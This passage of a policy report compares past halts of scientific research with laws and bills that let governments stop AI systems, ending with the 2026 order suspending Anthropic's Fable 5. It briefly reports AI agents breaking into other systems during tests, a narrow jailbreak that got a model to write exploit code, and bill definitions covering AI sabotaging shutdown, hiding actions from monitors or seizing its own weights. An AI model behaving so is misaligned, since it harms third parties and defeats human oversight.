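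The inspectors also found faults that went well beyond one study. The boards had never discussed most studies at a full meeting, because a subcommittee had in effect already decided on them. The medical school boards had written no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. The office suspended the assurance because the boards were not doing the review that Hopkins had promised. It did not claim that the other studies were dangerous, and it praised the board members' sincere commitment.

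Hopkins and its affiliates, seven institutions in all, had to stop all federally funded research on human subjects at once. They could enrol new volunteers only in extraordinary cases that the office approved in advance. Existing volunteers could continue only where this was in their best interests, an exception that protected patients being treated for fatal diseases. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, summarising the *Baltimore Sun*, put the total at 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants.

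News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* reported that Hopkins had received $301 million in federal research money the year before the suspension, more than any other medical school. Hopkins called the suspension "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", and its dean protested that patients needed the therapies under study. But Hopkins complied, and it also agreed to suspend privately funded studies that the FDA regulated.

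Two days later Hopkins submitted a plan to correct the faults, which included another review board and training for board members. On 22 July the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) accepted the plan and reinstated the assurance, with conditions. Lower-risk studies that qualified for a quicker review could resume if a board had properly approved them. Any other study could resume only if minutes showed that a full board had discussed and approved it individually within the past year. The rest stayed suspended until a board did so. Hopkins also had to send monthly progress reports. It still disputed the findings about how its boards worked, but the office replied that Hopkins had offered no new information.

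The suspension lasted three days for Hopkins as a whole, but longer for studies that no full review board had considered. In the autumn, the Office for Human Research Protections acknowledged that Hopkins had begun making substantive corrections.

Hopkins had held a valid assurance the whole time. After the office criticised its procedures in October 2000, Hopkins sent a report explaining them. The office later said that neither this report nor Hopkins's written policies showed that the boards were skipping most studies, which it learned only from the three-day visit. An AI regulator that only read safety frameworks could be misled in the same way. The system of written promises made it easy to stop the research quickly, but nobody stopped the hexamethonium study in time, and the visit came only after Roche's death.

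Safety concerns had also halted trials at medical schools in Oklahoma, Alabama, North Carolina and Massachusetts after 1998, as they did at Hopkins. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, now wants to use assurances for laboratory safety too. Institutions it funds currently register a biosafety committee and update its membership every year. In a draft policy, NIH (2026) proposes that they instead submit a written assurance for its approval, valid for four years, and post all incident reports on a public website.

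### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The NIH draft would replace rules that began with a halt scientists called themselves. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. It knew of no one who had been harmed and had no legal authority over other scientists, but as far as anyone knows, researchers respected the moratorium.

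In February 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, but they continued to rule out the most dangerous ones. NIH turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest work to P4 for the most hazardous. But the guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they did not bind companies that took no federal money.

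Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a local newspaper had published an exposé. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 on 7 July 1976 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes this as a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it applied only to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council called it a "good faith" moratorium, which suggests that it was relying on the universities to cooperate.

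Meanwhile, the city set up a board to advise it. The city manager told the council that some people wanted the board to include both supporters and opponents of the research (Sullivan, 1976). The final board was a panel of citizens, which recommended letting the work continue under extra conditions. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council adopted the board's recommendations in February 1977. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had fought for a ban, but according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, he joined the rest of the council in voting unanimously for the ordinance.

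The Cambridge City Council's ordinance required an institution to write a manual of safety procedures, train all laboratory staff and submit the manual to a city biohazards committee. An AI company's safety framework is a similar document, but the company usually decides for itself whether the framework is good enough. The city also regulated companies. In a 1981 debate, Councillor Sandra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves" (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

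The worst fears about recombinant DNA did not come true, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. Opponents of AI regulation can fairly call this a false alarm, but the halt did little harm because it was short and allowed safer experiments to continue. Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, credits the debate for the biotechnology boom in Cambridge's Kendall Square. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

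The recombinant DNA case is strong evidence that advanced economies sometimes stop promising research because of speculative danger. It is weaker evidence that they would stop AI research, because researchers had asked for the first halt themselves, the experiments were easy to describe, and hardly anyone had invested in the technology. Genentech, the first well-known company built on it, opened only in 1976.

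### The pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other organism in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn how it could evolve or how to make vaccines against it. In 2011, two research groups revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories admitted to mishandling anthrax and flu viruses. That October, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work, including those with private funding, to pause voluntarily.

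The pause lasted just over three years while the government decided how to judge proposals involving viruses that might cause a pandemic. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for them. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy-making seldom moves as quickly as science and technology.

The second halt began more abruptly. Universities had prepared for a stricter policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that an executive order signed on 5 May required officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would cut off such projects in foreign countries of concern,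 or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others.

By July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and a senior NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, some of the halted experiments had been standard and safe in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years. New tuberculosis drugs would save many lives, so mistakenly halting this research could do serious harm.

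The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for missing it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or helping it resist a vaccine. The government will not fund a project that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the consequences for society could be serious. If a project could only "potentially" produce one, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists whose work unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If scientists break the rules,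 they or their institutions can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years.

It is hard to distinguish a substantial risk from a potential one. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls but thinks officials could apply this policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to chill all infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society says the country should pay for safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

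Under the new policy, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects paused until the agency has its own detailed rules and the review body exists. The government's policy gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing guidance, 17 November in one passage and mid-January 2027 in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the NIH guidance as pending in mid-November 2026, sixteen months after the July 2025 suspensions.

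The tuberculosis researchers could do little to shorten the wait, because the government had not finished writing the rules. Hopkins, by contrast, could end its suspension by meeting a list of requirements, and it had a plan ready in two days. If a government halts an AI group to make it take precautions, the order has to list the precautions that would end the halt.

### What carries over to AI

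The table shows what gave each halt its force, whether it applied to privately funded work, and who had to act before the work could resume.

| Halt | What gave it force | Did it apply to privately funded work? | Who had to act to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' moratorium, 1974 | Agreement among researchers | Yes, but only by consent | The scientists |
| Cambridge, 1976 | The universities' good faith, then a city ordinance | Yes, within the city | The city council |
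| Johns Hopkins, 2001 | Federal research money | Partly, because Hopkins agreed | Hopkins, with federal approval |
| Virus research, 2014 | Federal research money | By request only | The federal government |
| Virus research, 2025 | Federal research money | No | The federal government |

Federal officials could stop Hopkins because it depended on federal money. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so threatening to withhold federal funds would have little effect on them. To bind them with assurances, a legislature would have to make assurances a condition of doing the work, whoever pays for it. The U.S. government acknowledges the same limit in biology, conceding in a footnote to its 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would take further legislation. For now, it only encourages institutions without federal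 money to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

In each case, officials also knew where to find the work. P3 containment requires a specially built laboratory, and the Hopkins suspension was a letter to three named executives. Large training runs are just as easy to find, but research on new methods and the modification of open-weight models are not. Even the 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational biology, including the design of new organisms, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose the milder approach of monitoring AI in biology. Regulators who want to halt AI research therefore can't borrow much from the rules for viruses.

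Agreement about the danger made some of these halts much easier. Hopkins's own investigation had concluded that the experiment most likely killed Roche, and the people who called for the 1974 moratorium were leading experts in the technique. Experts disagree about which gain-of-function experiments are too dangerous, and both federal halts on that research were prolonged while officials tried to define which experiments to restrict. AI researchers disagree at least as much about the dangers of AI.

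The Office for Human Research Protections did not need to judge how dangerous 2,400 studies were, because it could check whether a board had met and discussed them. This is one reason to base halts on missing precautions rather than estimated danger. But the office had detailed regulations to enforce, and nobody has yet settled what an adequate safety review of an AI model would contain.

Private investment is probably the biggest difference. Cambridge wrote its rules before much of an industry existed to oppose them, whereas AI companies have spent enormous sums and have shareholders who expect a return. A frontier developer could lose its place among the leaders during a six-month halt like the one in Cambridge, so it would have strong reason to fight the order in court and in the legislature. A short halt with clear conditions might work better. Hopkins objected bitterly to its suspension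 but produced an acceptable plan in two days, and a company losing revenue every day would have a similar reason to hurry.

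## Laws and bills that let a government stop AI work

Cutting off federal money would not stop a frontier developer, so a government that wants to stop one needs a law that binds developers directly. Several countries have laws that let an authority take an AI product or service out of use. American lawmakers have proposed broader powers but had enacted none by December 2026.

### Seven laws out of forty

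Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, searched forty instruments for binding rules about stopping AI. They include statutes, an executive order, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Perez counted rules that let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required a system's makers to build in the ability to halt it. Seven instruments had such a rule: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act.

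The Californian act qualified because of a narrow requirement. A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the provider's system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Everyone else can keep using the system.

"Seven out of forty" also makes the law look sparser than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with the same problem. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company commitments, most of which have no legal force. All seven binding rules come from the remaining fifteen national and regional instruments.

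The seven rules let a government stop a system in operation, a service or a sale, but none is aimed at the decision to develop a model. The only promises in the collection to hold back development or deployment are voluntary ones, in the Seoul commitments and the developers' frameworks.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also examined whether anyone stops harmful AI in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions for the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. The models recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and what could have. Perez settled the models' disagreements by rules fixed beforehand and dropped 187 incidents in which AI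 was incidental to the harm.

In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the other 241 incidents, companies chose to stop the system in 76, government agencies stopped it in 58, courts in 41, platforms and cloud providers in 34, and cut-offs built into the system in 32. Government agencies and courts together stopped the system in about 8% of the 1,213 incidents.

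Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing, and in 506 of those it was legal authority rather than technology. How strongly this supports new powers depends heavily on one of Perez's coding rules. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Harms from information make up 236 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 236 were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share of the 632 cases would fall from 80% to 43%.

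For AI agents, the result is the opposite. Something was missing in 35 of the incidents involving them, and in 30 of those it was the technology. Half of those 30 incidents involved vehicles and only six involved software agents, so the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. But they suggest that the power to order a stop may be of little use unless someone has already built the means to carry it out.

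The database also contains only what people report, and a stop that quietly prevents harm seldom makes the news, so the 80% is not the share of dangerous AI that goes unstopped. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they matched on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models' answers matched, five needed correction. Most of the incidents also involve products in use, so they are weak evidence about how often a government should have interrupted a developer's training or testing.

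### The European Union's power over models

Of the seven binding laws, only the EU's AI Act has a rule aimed at general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other products. Since August 2026, the European Commission can require a provider under Article 93 to restrict access to such a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

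The Commission may act where it considers the measure "necessary and appropriate". This loose standard allows it to act before anyone is hurt but gives a provider little idea of what would prompt an order. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. It has less guidance on how to resume sales. Perez found no full explanation, in this law or any of the others, of when a halted system may return.

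Separate rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Their makers must include a "stop" button or similar control, but no public authority can press it. National authorities can give the company up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. If the Commission finds one country's order justified, every other member state must restrict the system too.

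One of these rules resembles a halt for a missing safety commitment. If a high-risk system persistently lacks its technical documentation, the national authority must restrict, prohibit or recall it, even without showing that the system is dangerous. The rule applies to a product rather than an organisation, so the maker's research can continue.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to hold back, withdraw or recall a model whose risks to society are unacceptable. Under the code, those risks include people losing the ability to shut a model down. But each company judges for itself whether its models' risks are acceptable.

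The main gap in the AI Act is its exemption for research. The Act does not apply to models that exist solely for scientific research and development, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. If a company were training a dangerous model in Europe, the Commission would probably have no power under the Act to interrupt it.

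The exemption may soon affect a real case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their agents had broken into other systems during tests. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the exemption meant the Act did not cover such testing.

The exemption could be hard to apply, as OpenAI's case shows. The unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack seems to qualify. But the incident also involved GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released by 9 July, two days before the break-in began. Lawyers could also argue about whether a laboratory test becomes a test in real-world conditions once the agents reach the open internet.

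### South Korea, Vietnam, China and the United Kingdom

Since 2020, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no institution exists to organise its use. This spread also makes a mistaken order more likely, as in the earlier example of ten agencies that could each halt a harmless project. Companies may also have no shutdown function to activate, since the science minister can only recommend that they build one.

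South Korea's AI act, in force since January 2026, gives the science minister power over operators that breach their safety duties. Those duties include managing risks throughout a system's life and responding to accidents. The act defines an operator as someone who develops and provides AI, or who provides products or services based on somebody else's AI. A laboratory that provides nothing to anyone does not seem to be an operator under this definition.

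Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly than any other national law that Perez examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension, recall or fresh assessment without waiting for the company to fail first. Systems that were already running have a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance, but the authorities can ask for a suspension during that period if they find a risk of serious harm.

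China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it and fix the cause, for instance by training the model further. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, regulators may suspend the service. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Rules for humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, also require a provider to limit or stop its service when it discovers a major security threat.

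A Chinese company is therefore more likely to receive an order under these rules for a chatbot that gives forbidden answers than for a dangerous model it does not release. But the Chinese state has many other ways to stop a private laboratory.

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but no AI law lets the institute stop one.

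### Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

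The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity, and the order's test for a covered model concerns only cybersecurity. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI development or release, so it gives officials no power to halt either. But another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

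In September, Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits. Perez found nothing in the accord about halting a system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

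US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give a federal official explicit power to stop AI systems. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier. The incident made the bill more urgent but may not have inspired it, since the draft is dated 13 July.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. There are four kinds of covered incident:

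- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

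Only one of the four requires anybody to suffer harm, so the secretary could sometimes act before a disaster, but only after an incident has happened. The secretary could not issue an order just because they expected a catastrophe or found that a company had made no safety commitments. The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill.

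The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and other structured tests. This avoids discouraging companies from testing. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident its sponsors cite. The secretary could argue that a structured test ends when the agents escape it. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to score well on the exercises.

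A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. While the order was in force, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and tell users how the order might affect them, and the department would check that it had complied. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion would reach the EU's maximum fine in a month.

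The bill has no procedure for ending an order. A company that corrected the fault in the third week would have missed the deadline for reconsideration, and the bill does not specify what proof the secretary should accept that the system is safe again.

According to Perez, the bill had only one cosponsor, Moran, and the House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. Congressman Ted Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that the bill was urgent because attacks by rogue agents were continuing. The bill had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

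### Other bills in Congress

The nearest Senate equivalent, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, is weaker. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but would let the company decide when to use it. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, arguing that such an open-ended duty might extend to search engines and to software that doctors use to check prescriptions. Paul wanted a committee to study superintelligence first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

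Paul's objection applies more to a loosely drafted bill than to the idea. The House bill addresses it by covering only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. The blocked request does not show how many senators would have voted for Kennedy's bill. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither Kennedy's bill nor rival ones from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had a timetable for a vote.

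Meanwhile, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a broader bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and Stan reports that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

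Three stronger proposals were under consideration by early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to arrange evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. It revises the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, which already sought federal oversight of both development and deployment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

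The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Department's AI centre could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, or the resources the developer put into building them. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the act became law, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers may have gone through several generations of models.

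### California's return to the kill switch

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, two years before the federal bills. Before training a very large model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the finished model and every modified version that the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters needed a similar ability. The developer also had to write down in advance when it would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

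Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill paid too little attention to where people would use a model, and so would apply strict standards even to basic functions.

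Newsom had a point that the bill would miss some dangerous uses of AI by smaller developers. The hypothetical start-up in the earlier comparison of triggers, which turned an open-weight model into a hacking tool, would have stayed far below the bill's compute threshold. But this was a reason to widen the bill, not to reject any shutdown duty. It also cannot have been his only objection, because SB 53, which he signed the following year, applies only to developers of very large models too.

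California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases outside testing in which a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act has the same wording. As Perez points out, neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model, even after such a report.

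In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill, including the kill switch. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, as the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

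California Governor Gavin Newsom's plan would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human help. It would set minimum standards for every AI developer. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as deployment, so the plan covers more than the releases emphasised in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

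The recommendations go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, because they would give control over shutdowns to the state rather than the developer. They also address his objection that the bill covered only the largest models by including all developers, though the standards would apply to harmless university laboratories unless the legislature exempted them.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsom has also urged Congress to adopt the plan, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed.

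### The powers compared

The table leaves out California's recommendations and December's three federal proposals, whose details may still change. "General law" means the stopping provision has no review procedure of its own, so a company would have to use the country's ordinary rules for challenging official decisions.

| Instrument | Who may order a stop | Trigger | Does it reach unreleased models? | Review | How work may restart |
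|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission, for general-purpose models | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Probably not, because of the research exemption | EU courts | No set conditions |
| South Korea, informatization act (in force) | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Possibly, since it names developers | Recipient may refuse for good cause | No set conditions |
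| South Korea, AI act (in force) | Science minister | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties | Apparently not, since an operator must provide something | General law | When the operator corrects the breach |
| Vietnam, AI law (in force) | State agencies | A serious incident | Unclear, though developers have duties | General law | After a new assessment, if the agency requires one |
| China, 2023 measures (in force) | Regulators | Refusal to correct illegal content, or serious circumstances | No, only services to the public | General law | No set conditions |
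| US Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Nobody | None | It creates no stopping power | None needed | Does not arise |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | None | Some duties begin with training, but there is no stopping power | None needed | Does not arise |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Yes, including training runs | None for the developer's own decision | The developer decides |
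| AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident outside testing | No, unless officials widen the definition | Secretary, then a federal appeals court | No set conditions |

### A group that has released nothing

A laboratory funded by investors could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations without adopting a safety framework, sell nothing, and have its staff use the model continuously to design a better one. No law in the table clearly allows a government to stop such a laboratory.

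South Korea's older act comes closest to letting a government halt a research group for lacking safety commitments, because an agency can give a shutdown order to a developer as well as to a provider. But the agency would have to believe that harm to people's lives or bodies was imminent, and a missing safety framework does not show that. Vietnam's agencies could order a halt only if there were a serious incident. California's SB 53 applies to a laboratory once it begins a large enough training run, but most of the duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and none of the duties requires a laboratory to stop work.

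As introduced, the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the laboratory either. It applies to companies that offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year, considering the need to cover groups whose work could advance AI for national security purposes. A secretary might use this clause to cover the laboratory, but a court could find that the power to update a definition does not include the power to drop its main conditions. Even if the laboratory were covered, the secretary could not act until an incident occurred outside testing.

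Some of the newer proposals would cover a laboratory that has not released its model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have to test the model before the laboratory's own staff could use it, and officials could limit how fast later models improved. California's recommendations would require independent checks during training and allow the state to cap the use of AI to build better AI. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require the laboratory to apply for a permit before doing any "advanced" work. The MONITOR Act's licence, by contrast, applies at release, which the laboratory might delay for years.

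Under the SAFE AI Act and California's plan, the government would write the safety standards, so the laboratory could not meet them by publishing its own vague framework. Until a legislature passes such a law, officials who want to stop such a laboratory will have to use a law written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

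## Who may order a halt, on what evidence, and with what review

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is the clearest case so far of a government stopping something a frontier developer was doing, and a good test of the objection from legitimacy. Even if an AI model is dangerous, people can reasonably object to an order when they don't know which law permits it, what the evidence is, how the developer can respond, or what would end it.

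### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked dangerous-looking requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company itself had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

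Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. (Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.)

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

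The two sides gave very different accounts of why this happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks compared the jailbroken model to a working cyber weapon and said the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed how the company had handled vulnerabilities.

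Anthropic replied that the trick amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any trick. The company complied but warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop practically all new releases.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a select group use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

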